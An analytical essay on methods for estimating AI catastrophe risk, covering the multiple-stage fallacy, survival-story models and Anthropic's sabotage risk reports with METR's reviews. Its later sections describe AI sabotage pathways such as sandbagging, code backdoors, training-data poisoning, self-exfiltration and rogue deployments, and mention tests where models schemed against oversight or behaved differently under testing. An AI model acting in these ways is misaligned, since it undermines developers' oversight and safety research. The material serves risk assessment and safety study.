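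Suppose, using invented numbers, that a competent civilisation would meet each of the 16 conditions 98% of the time, and an incompetent one 70% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that ours is competent, each condition has a 72.8% chance of being met, and treating the conditions as independent would put the chance of survival at 0.6%. The correct figure is 7.5%, nearly all of it from the competent case. Halving the list to eight conditions would raise that only to 14%, whereas raising the chance of competence to 50% would raise it to 36%. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how likely humanity is to be competent, and Soares's chief evidence on that question is the American response to COVID-19.

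The list also omits the premise that an AGI acting against people would defeat them. Someone who doubts that premise will also doubt that a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought Carlsmith's method was prone to what his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

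Yudkowsky describes three mistakes in forecasts that break an outcome into stages. Forecasters condition later stages too weakly on earlier ones, or not at all. For example, someone who imagines Trump winning the early contests should also imagine having been wrong about his appeal. Forecasters also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Finally, they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable.

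The first mistake can be large. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing any given stage, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The real chance of passing all six is 26.6%, because each success is evidence that the candidate is strong. The chance of passing the next stage therefore rises from 50% to 82%, then 89%, and then about 90%.

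Multiplying those correct probabilities is entirely valid. For any events at all,

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The probabilities of dependent events can be multiplied as long as each is conditional on all the earlier events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could end civilisation, has three quantities that are conditional on the same catastrophe but not on one another, so multiplying them is valid only if they are independent given that catastrophe.

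Yudkowsky also accused the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the fallacy, over his estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) works. Kaufman replied that every figure was conditional on the earlier ones and that the alternative routes people had suggested were much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader passed on a recollection that the top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Trump's nomination is weak evidence against Silver, because it is a single case and 2% events sometimes happen. The markets' 74% is somewhat better evidence, because it suggests that his estimates for the later stages were wrong even given the earlier ones.

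Soares argued that trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages pushes the total probability toward 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% falls between these, and his six probabilities have a geometric mean of 61%. For six stages to give a total of 77%, that mean would have to be 96%, and many people would feel uncomfortable giving probabilities that high six times in a row.

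Carlsmith had foreseen the objection, and his three-premise version also gave about 5%. But he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions, so the agreement is weak evidence. Soares ran a better test on himself. He got 77% from three premises, then quickly assigned numbers to all six and got 69%. The extra premises seem to have lowered his estimate even though he knew about the bias, but the eight-point drop is small compared with the gap between 5% and 77%. The bias might be larger in someone less willing than Soares to use extreme probabilities.

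Carlsmith agreed that his product is a lower bound, since somebody might, for example, build a dangerous system out of curiosity without a strong incentive, but he doubted that such routes account for most of the risk. He was also considering raising his estimate for the fifth premise, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to end in full loss of control than he had assumed.

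Carlsmith did not accept that forecasters should avoid long conjunctions. In his replies to Soares, he gave the example of being hit by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction requires several unlikely events, and someone who estimated its probability in one step might overlook some of them. If a hidden factor links several premises, such as Trump being an effective campaigner, Carlsmith would make that factor a separate premise.

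### The same bias in reverse

A list of things that must all go right can understate the chance of survival for the same reason that Silver's list understated Trump's chances. Soares gave an example, using numbers that were not his own estimates. Suppose humanity needs three things to survive: 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. A cautious person might assign these 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if some of these are missing. If having all three guarantees survival, and missing one or more leaves a 20% chance, the total is 38%.

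Lists of separate routes to disaster can overstate risk in a related way. Ten independent routes at 1% each carry a total risk of 9.6%. If a forecaster puts each at 5% because that seems modest, the total becomes 40%. Support theory gives a reason to expect such overestimates, since naming a possibility often makes it seem more probable. The error is also harder to see than Silver's, because people who make disjunctive arguments rarely write down every route and combine the probabilities. A critic may therefore have no individual figures to challenge.

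### One event written two ways

Calling a risk conjunctive or disjunctive describes how someone has written it down. Let X be any event and B any other event, even an unrelated coin toss. Then

X = (X and B) or (X and not B)

X = (X or B) and (X or not B)

The same event can be written as a disjunction or a conjunction. Suppose a catastrophe has a 5% chance and we toss an unrelated fair coin. As a disjunction, the catastrophe happens if either "catastrophe and heads" or "catastrophe and tails" is true. Each has a 2.5% chance, and they add up to 5%. As a conjunction, the catastrophe happens if both "catastrophe or heads" and "catastrophe or tails" are true. The first has a 52.5% chance, and the second has about a 9.5% chance given the first, so their product is again 5%.

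Carlsmith's argument that catastrophe requires all of his premises can also be stated as an argument that the failure of any one of them prevents it. His appendix restates it this way, with a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares correctly objected that this did nothing to correct the bias, since it is the same calculation subtracted from 100%. Checking for the bias would mean estimating the chance of survival from scratch, based on what survival requires, and seeing whether the two estimates add up to 100%.

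Some ways of dividing an event are still more useful than others, because some parts are easier to estimate. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith estimates whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, instead of whether it reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Humanity could survive one dangerous system and still be in danger from the next.

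A forecaster can account for this by combining the two forms, as one contributor to the debate did for successive AGI projects. For the first project to cause a catastrophe, its AI must have an incentive to take over, its developers must fail to align it with human interests, it must gain access to real-world resources, and it must be powerful enough to succeed. The contributor's probabilities, each conditional on the previous steps, were

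0.35 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 5.25%

Much more pessimistic figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% still give only a 45% risk for this project. The total risk is higher over many projects, because only one has to end in catastrophe. Five independent projects at 5.25% each would carry a total risk of 24%, and twenty would carry 66%. The contributor expected a very large number of projects but estimated the overall risk at about 25%, because the projects' outcomes would be correlated and alignment and monitoring should improve with practice. The same person could therefore accurately describe the risk as conjunctive for one project and disjunctive for the whole series.

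### How 42 survey answers became 1.6%

An entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, used Carlsmith's structure to study uncertainty about the individual probabilities. Its author dropped the 2070 deadline and surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The estimated risk was 18.7% when calculated without allowing for the spread of their answers.

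The author then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each took its answer to every question from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplied the results. One very low answer makes the whole product tiny, and a high answer elsewhere cannot make up for it, because no probability can exceed 100%. About half of the artificial forecasts came out below 3%, while around 5% of them were at 50% or more. The author summarised them with a geometric mean of the odds, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.6%. (A geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root.)

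If the spread represents uncertainty about how dangerous the world is, the chance of catastrophe is the average of the possible risks, not that 1.6%. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. Catastrophe then happens about 15% of the time, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to only 2%. Uncertainty about the risk makes a low-risk world more likely than the average suggests, as the author argued, but it does not lower the average.

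A geometric mean is easier to defend when it combines different people's forecasts. But these 5,000 forecasts were made by randomly mixing respondents' answers, which separated answers that may belong together. Suppose half the respondents give 80% for each of two stages and half give 20%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives totals of 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Mixing the answers lowers the average to 25%. People's estimates for different stages seem likely to be correlated. Among reviewers of Carlsmith's report, estimates were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of stages, although there were few reviewers. The contest entry acknowledged that its method does not work when the answers are correlated.

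### Perpetual motion and other reasons for confidence

Another objection to Soares's argument is that a list of obstacles cannot justify near-certainty of ruin, because something missing from the model might make the obstacles irrelevant. AI progress might stall for decades, or alignment might turn out to be easy. Physicists are sure that no perpetual-motion machine will work because the laws of physics rule out every design, including designs nobody has thought of, not because they can list dozens of ways a machine might fail. Confidence that the next commercial flight will not crash also has a general basis, the record of millions of earlier flights. No law of physics forbids a good outcome from AGI, and there is no record of similar cases.

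A list of conditions can sometimes justify confidence without a general law. A gambler who bets that ten independent events will all happen, each with a 50% chance, will lose 99.9% of the time. That calculation is reliable because the probabilities are known and the events are independent. Soares's conditions meet neither requirement, so his case depends on his general reason, that humanity lacks competence. That reason is much weaker than a law of physics.

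The objection is strongest against estimates above 90% and much weaker against an estimate of 60%. One defender of high estimates compared the question to asking in 2015 whether a badly programmed self-driving car would ever kill anyone. A sceptic could have listed reasons it might not happen, such as a halt in AI progress, without bringing the probability below 50%. The objection also applies to very low estimates, because a 5% chance of catastrophe is a 95% chance of avoiding one. A forecaster who reaches that figure through a chain of doubtful steps also has no law of physics to support it.

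### Five stages and two dozen problems

The dispute resumed in 2025, when a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligent AI. The review put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%, as Harms recounts in a reply to it. Max Harms is an alignment researcher at MIRI. The blogger's five stages were:

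| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods also fail | 30% |
| People do not shut the systems down after a near miss | 40% |
| The systems are able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, saying that each probability was conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. Harms replied that stating this condition does not guarantee that the probabilities have been adjusted enough. He especially objected to giving each stage a cautious probability based on a general sense that the future is uncertain. Someone who did this for each of the next hundred years, with a 99% chance of surviving each year, would put the chance of extinction at 63%. Harms also named dangers that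 the stages leave out, including a gradual loss of human influence and a single rogue system that holds humanity hostage. Bentham's Bulldog had counted deliberate misuse separately, at 8%.

Better conditioning could raise the estimate, because if ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than expected, and the people in charge may be less careful. Doubling the chance that sophisticated methods fail, to 60%, and raising the chance of no shutdown to 60% would bring the total to 7.8%. Setting each of the last three stages to 100% would bring it to 27%. To reach a higher figure, a critic would have to reject the 70% chance that ordinary training works, or add routes to catastrophe that the list omits. Harms does both. He argues that training on human approval rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear, and that current models seem friendly partly because they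 are too weak to do serious harm.

In another exchange, about how AI training generalises, the pessimist argued that an AI which behaves well while it is weaker than people could behave differently once it is stronger. Perhaps two dozen things would change in between, and developers could not get them all right on the first attempt. The other side replied that this resembles the multiple-stage fallacy, because it multiplies too many stages. If each of 24 problems has an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all do is only 29%. Reaching 90% would require 99.6% for each. That sounds absurdly confident, but the calculation assumes that the problems are separate, which they may not be.

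Image generators now handle hands, birds, colour and composition because the same training improves many abilities together. Someone who assumed that an AI had to learn each skill separately could have wrongly predicted that it would surely fail at one of them. If good behaviour generalises as these skills did, success on one of the 24 problems makes success on the others more likely, and 29% is too low.

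The comparison is weaker when developers must succeed on the first attempt. Early image generators made many bad pictures, and developers improved them over several versions because a bad picture does little harm. Developers might not get a second try with an AI powerful enough to take over. A team's record with less dangerous systems gives some reason to expect success if the team repeatedly prevented problems before they occurred, but much less if it found each problem only after something went wrong.

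## Counting the ways humanity could survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 article in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would have to happen for humanity to escape an AI catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith and Soares both asked what would have to happen to cause one. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and the article sorts the futures in which that happens into four "survival stories".

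"Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world in which AIs merely hold political power. A survival story counts only if it holds for a few thousand years.

### Four stories and their obstacles

In a **technical plateau**, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this will happen, partly because AI systems could help design better ones. They also think that even AIs of roughly human ability could threaten humanity if millions of them ran much of the economy and many weapons systems. Some sceptics argue that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written text for training, but over thousands of years such problems may only delay progress.

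In a **cultural plateau**, humanity bans AI research. Governments do not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, and even if they did, each would gain by continuing while others stopped. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier triggers for a ban, and point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But car accidents kill over a million people a year, and cars have not been banned. No accident has yet influenced a technology for a thousand years.

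**Alignment**, as the article uses the word, requires only that powerful AIs have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity, even if they are indifferent to people. One obstacle is that companies will build AI workers to advance their own interests against those of rivals. Another is that AIs and people may compete for scarce resources and over who controls whom. An AI that ignored humanity and left for space would also be useless to its developer, who would then build a less indifferent one. The article also finds little promise in the best-known alignment technique, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly.

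With **oversight**, dangerous AIs exist but people reliably detect and disable them. Every safeguard relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks accumulate. A 0.1% chance of disaster per year becomes 63% over 1,000 years. Keeping the total under 5% for that long would require an annual risk of about 1 in 20,000. Safety tools may improve along with AI, but probably not at a steady pace, and any new capability that got ahead of them could create a dangerous period.

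### The calculation

The authors treat the stories as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Writing T, C, A and O for technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight,

P(destruction) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

They consider five imaginary forecasters. Except in the last column, each percentage below is the chance that a story succeeds if the stories to its left have failed.

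| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable, given the obstacles, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk to 5%, they must be 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work in that case.

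The percentages are illustrations, and the obstacles do not determine them. A reader could accept every obstacle and still not know whether to give alignment 20% or 60%. Such differences multiply, so the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The article applies that ratio to the chances of survival, but those differ only by a factor of about three.)

### Missing ways to survive

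Omitting a survival story from the list makes the risk look too high, whereas omitting a way to fail from a safety case makes it look too low. If a fifth story would succeed 20% of the time when the other four had failed, the true risk would be 0.8 times the calculated risk. The moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25% to 5%, and the pessimist's from 65.6% to 52.5%.

Carlsmith also multiplied conditional probabilities, but his product is a lower bound on the risk because catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. In the survival model, the product is an upper bound because catastrophe requires all four stories to fail, and humanity might survive even then. Both bounds depend on the individual probabilities being right. If 90% is too high for each story, the risk could exceed the strong optimist's 0.01%.

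Leonard Dung raises this problem of omission in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, one of four commentaries the journal published. Dung imagines a world with many superhuman AIs, perhaps none of them aligned, that keep one another from taking over. Humanity might survive for much the same reason that no person has yet destroyed it: nobody can do it alone, and large groups struggle to coordinate.

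The original article mentioned such a standoff and classified it as a form of oversight. Dung replies that forecasters who did not think of the standoff when they chose a probability for oversight will overestimate the risk, even if the definition of oversight technically includes it. Dung also thinks that adding a line for "other survival stories" would not help, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not imagined. This objection seems too strong, because leaving out the line amounts to giving those scenarios a probability of zero. But the car fault tree experiment suggests that people would give the line too low a probability.

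*AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics* (2025) accepts worlds with many AIs as a fifth story. It offers a simple model in which each superintelligent AI has a probability p of being aligned. With only one such AI, humanity survives with probability p. With many, a share p of them are aligned, and if the AIs bargain instead of fighting, humanity survives with roughly that share of the resources. Cappelen and colleagues add that the AIs might fight, that the misaligned ones might destroy humanity anyway, and that aligned ones might be less capable. The model also doesn't cover the hardest version of Dung's example, in which no AI is aligned and so none bargains on humanity's behalf.

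The paper also concedes that its method gives an upper bound, but doubts that the bound is far too high. It compares the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on it. This analogy assumes what is in dispute. People know why guests miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside extremely powerful AI.

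Dung proposes using both methods, with stories of destruction giving a lower bound on the risk and stories of survival giving an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. This check is useful only when the same person supplies both sets of numbers and defines catastrophe the same way in each. Soares's 77% and the alignment fan's 21.6% conflict because the two forecasters disagree about AI, so the conflict doesn't show a mistake in either calculation.

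### Stories that do not guarantee survival

The upper bound also depends on each story being enough to save humanity. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, questions this using a distinction from Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up as many AI systems gradually weaken political and economic institutions, until some shock causes a collapse. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, in which no single bank could wreck the economy but the whole system has become fragile. Fairly weak AI might be enough to cause such a collapse, so humanity could reach a technical plateau and still be in danger.

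Cappelen and colleagues answer that if weak AIs could destroy humanity over several centuries, they were powerful enough to count as a threat, so there was no technical plateau in the article's sense. This definition keeps the model consistent but changes what forecasters must estimate. Suppose the moderate optimist's 50% was the chance that AI progress stalls, and a world with stalled AI has a 10% chance of slow ruin. Slow ruin then adds 5 percentage points to the total risk, raising it from 6.25% to 11.25%. A forecaster who adopts the stricter definition must instead lower the 50%.

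Vredenburgh would also widen the definition of existential risk to include futures in which people survive with unacceptably low wellbeing, for example because AIs take most of the resources. The authors acknowledge the omission and think the definition should be chosen for its usefulness. They doubt the change would matter much, because competition that pushed people down to subsistence would probably go on to drive them extinct. Yet their article describes AIs that seize the Earth and keep humans in something like a wildlife refuge, so AI control need not end in extinction. A wider definition can only raise the risk, though nobody in the exchange estimates by how much.

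Vredenburgh also doubts that caution alone would produce a ban. Each new AI system adds very little risk, so a rule against policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm might never apply to any single decision, even if the decisions together were dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year of development also makes later development harder to stop, and that a proper use of the rule would count this, but they agree that the problem is a serious obstacle in practice. Judging decisions one at a time can understate total risk in the same way as rebutting failure pathways one at a time.

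### Disputed obstacles

Other critics accept the structure but dispute the probabilities. Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that conflict between AIs and people need not lead to destruction. Nation-states have conflicting goals and seek power, but this alone does not show that they will wipe out humanity. Power is useful for almost any goal, but an AI might want only a limited amount of it, or might also want to avoid violence. Svarc also finds the article's evidence about alignment techniques weak. It cites a collection of almost 100 alignment failures to criticise training on human feedback, but half of them are older than the technique.

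The authors reply that they meant to lower the estimated probability of alignment, not to prove that it will fail. They add that states deter one another because their powers are comparable, which might not be true of people and superintelligent AIs. They also cite newer evidence, including tests in which advanced models schemed against oversight or behaved differently when they believed they were being tested. These examples are more relevant than the old collection, but the misaligned behaviour they show is still well short of a wish to destroy humanity.

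Because any one story is enough for humanity to survive, a strong case for alignment would greatly lower the estimated total risk. Raising only the probability of successful alignment to 90% would cut the moderate optimist's total to 1.25% and the pessimist's from 65.6% to 7.3%, which is still above 5%.

To reach the cultural plateau, Cappelen and colleagues had suggested using accidents to build support for a ban. In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) object that allowing accidents may be unethical, and that a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, leaving no accident to use. They expect mass unemployment from rapid automation to be a better basis for a ban, because labour movements could organise against AI across borders.

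The reply denies that using accidents means causing them. It also points out that campaigns against automation, such as the Luddites' in the English textile industry, have usually won only delays, and that unrest in one country would not stop development in another. Rapid automation could even make a ban harder, because the economy would come to depend on AI. These are good reasons to doubt that a backlash would lead to a ban lasting thousands of years, but most of them also apply to accidents.

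### Overlap and conditioning

The stories can overlap. For example, humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway. The overlap causes no error as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on an island that two companies might send boats to. To calculate the chance of rescue, the castaway needs the chance that the second company sends a boat if the first does not. If both send boats, the calculation doesn't depend on which one gets the credit.

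Forecasters may not be able to supply such probabilities. The article calls the obstacles to the four stories "structurally independent" but later acknowledges that some of them overlap. Fallible safeguards make both alignment and oversight hard to ensure, and an AI in conflict with humanity is harder to control. If one story fails, the next may therefore be more likely to fail too.

Suppose the moderate optimist judged each story 50% likely to succeed without assuming that the earlier ones had failed. The technical plateau stays independent at 50%, since human competence has little influence on whether the science is possible. Suppose also that humanity is equally likely to be competent, which gives each of the other three stories an 80% chance of success, or incompetent, which gives each a 20% chance. Each story still has a 50% chance on average, but all three fail 26% of the time, not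 12.5%. Including the plateau's 50% chance of failure, the total risk is 13%, about twice the original 6.25%.

In this example, the correct conditional probabilities are 50% for a ban, 32% for alignment if there is no ban, and 24% for oversight if there is no ban and alignment has failed. A forecaster who used 50% for all three would repeat Silver's mistake about Trump and understate the danger. Listing more ways to survive would make the error worse. If the forecaster listed ten, gave each a 30% chance, and treated them as independent, the calculated risk would fall to 2.8%.

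Dependence could also lower the risk. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Without a disaster to alarm people, nobody bans further research, and a more powerful AI destroys humanity in 2040. They tell the story as a warning that preventing accidents can prevent a ban. But if accidents can lead to a ban, the absence of one may also be a sign that safety methods have been working. If this evidence raised the chances of alignment and oversight to 60% each, the moderate optimist's total risk would fall to 4%.

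## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Cappelen and colleagues reasoned about AI systems that nobody has built yet. AI companies face a narrower version of the same problem, because they have to judge whether the models they already run could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published such judgements since October 2025, and outside reviewers have examined several of them.

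### Nine pathways for Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first report as practice for duties that the company might later have under its own safety policy. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role.

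Anthropic named nine pathways. Each could help lead to a catastrophe, for example by ruining safety research, but none is a catastrophe in itself. In the pathways' names, "sandbagging" means deliberately doing poor work, and a "backdoor" is a hidden weakness in software. In "self-exfiltration", a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer outside the company. A "rogue deployment" is a copy of the model running inside the company without the usual safeguards.

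For each pathway, Anthropic considered four kinds of reassurance: limits on the model's capabilities, the model's goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to bad behaviour, and factors specific to the pathway.

| Pathway | Lack of motive | Monitoring and safeguards | Other moderate or strong reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Strong | Weak | Little dependence on AI for this research |
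| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | Moderate | Moderate | Ordinary security defences |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Strong | Moderate | None |
| Leaks that sabotage the AI developer | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Moderate | Strong | Limited stakes, security of the weights, limited capabilities |
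| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Moderate | Weak | Limited capabilities |
| Research sabotage within other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate | Limited use of Claude there |
| Decision sabotage within major governments | Strong | Moderate | Limited use of Claude there |

Three general claims about Opus 4 support most of these grades:

- **Claim 1:** it is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially ones that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
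- **Claim 2:** on complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- **Claim 3:** it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, although it might still misbehave in rare, isolated contexts.

Anthropic listed limited capabilities in the table only where they directly block a pathway. More often they help indirectly, because a simple monitor may be enough to catch an unskilled saboteur. The three general claims are most reassuring about schemes that require many careful steps. They are less reassuring about a single harmful act such as a leak, which takes little skill and only has to happen once. Anthropic therefore analysed each pathway in addition to making the general claims.

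Much of the case depends on Claude's goals. Lack of motive provides moderate or strong reassurance on all nine pathways, whereas monitoring is strong on one and weak on three. For leaks, lack of motive is the only reassurance rated above weak.

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability, because its staff did not think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. They also were not confident in any ranking of the pathways by expected harm. Without these numbers, a reader cannot apply the union bound. This could matter because Anthropic described several of the threats as carrying similar levels of risk, and nine equally likely pathways could together carry up to nine times the risk of any one of them.

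Anthropic chose nine pathways that it considered "sufficiently representative", so that a strong case against each would give fairly high assurance against catastrophe in general. It did not try to calculate total risk by adding up the risk from each one. It expected the overwhelming majority of the relevant risk to come from these nine or from similar pathways that the same safeguards would address. It declined to argue that the list was complete, and claimed only that the evidence in the report largely dealt with any severe sabotage pathway, listed or not.

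Treating the nine pathways as a sample is reasonable because it doesn't require the list to be complete. But the sample supports a conclusion about unlisted pathways only if the reasons for dismissing the listed ones apply to them too. For example, "no dangerous goals" applies to an unlisted pathway inside Anthropic, but "limited use of Claude in government" does not. Assurance about unlisted pathways therefore comes almost entirely from the three general claims.

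### METR's first review and the reports of early 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, saw unredacted drafts of the pilot report and some internal evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR graded 16 claims, including the claim that low risk on each of the nine pathways implies low sabotage risk overall. METR agreed with this claim and found the reasoning sufficient. Listing it separately is good practice because a reviewer can then reject it without disputing any individual pathway.

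METR also agreed that each pathway contributed little risk, but it only "mostly" agreed with Claims 2 and 3. It doubted that Claim 2 held for simple reasoning about misaligned goals, and it thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the model's goals and the reliability of monitoring. Those are the two main columns of the table, so a doubt about either one affects all nine rows. METR said these doubts slightly lowered its confidence in the conclusion. It still considered the risk low, citing experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4.

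In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which extended the exercise to several threat models, starting with sabotage, and a *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6. The argument about sabotage now had four claims. Three of them were that experience with earlier models and training methods gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that an alignment assessment had found no coherent dangerous goals, and that the model could not have undermined the assessment.

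The model's unreliability on complex tasks, which had been Claim 1 in 2025, became one piece of evidence that it could not have fooled its assessors. Anthropic seems to have based its argument less on what its models could do and more on what they were inclined to do. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed two versions of that report. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from its next major model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

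### The August 2026 formula

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expressed the argument mathematically. The report covers the situation as of 15 July, when the company's most capable models were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Axios reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

The threat model, now called "misalignment in high-stakes settings", is that an AI with powerful access inside an organisation might use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make serious harm more likely later. The list has eight pathways, the pilot's nine without leaks. In 2025 Anthropic called leaks the least well mitigated pathway and the most likely to cause a significant incident, but also the furthest removed from catastrophe. If that was right, leaving them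 out hardly changes the expected catastrophic harm.

Anthropic measures risk as expected harm, which is the size of each possible catastrophe multiplied by its probability and added up, after allowing for safeguards. Writing H for the total expected harm from misalignment:

H = H(listed) + H(unlisted) + H(engineered)

H(listed) is harm caused through the eight pathways by misalignment that arises unintentionally in training. H(unlisted) is harm caused by the same kind of misalignment through any other pathway. H(engineered) is harm caused by misalignment that a person or an AI introduced on purpose.

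Anthropic then divides the first term by the type of misalignment, not by pathway:

H(listed) = H(known) + H(pervasive) + H(context-dependent)

Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think its models have. The other two terms cover misalignment that it has no evidence of. Pervasive misalignment affects behaviour across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. Both terms include only severe misalignment, defined as misalignment that could contribute to a listed pathway, so milder forms add nothing to H(listed).

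Each of the three terms is a product:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Expected harms are easier to add than probabilities. The expected harms from each pathway sum exactly to the total expected harm, however strongly the pathways are correlated, as long as the analyst counts each harm only once.

Multiplying the average harm by the average share that safeguards fail to prevent can understate the risk. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to cause 10 units of harm or 1,000, and safeguards prevent all of the smaller harm and none of the larger. The expected remaining harm is 500 units, but multiplying the average harm, 505, by the average share that gets through, 50%, gives about 253. The last factor in the product must therefore give more weight to the worst cases, which may also be the hardest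 to mitigate.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that these equations are true but called them accounting identities, and doubted that anyone could measure the terms. Anthropic did not put numbers on them. Five of its eight claims supply verbal ratings instead:

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
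| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Covered by the rating for chance | Low (Claim 5) |

Of the other three claims, Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is meant to support a low value for H(unlisted). Claim 8 is that H(engineered) is low, because engineering such misalignment would be difficult and few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, does not directly give a rating for any term, but it supports most of the other ratings.

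Invented numbers show how the pieces fit together. Let one catastrophe be the unit of harm.

- **Known:** 100% × 0.5% × 20% = 0.1%
- **Pervasive:** 1% × 50% × 40% = 0.2%
- **Context-dependent:** 10% × 5% × 20% = 0.1%

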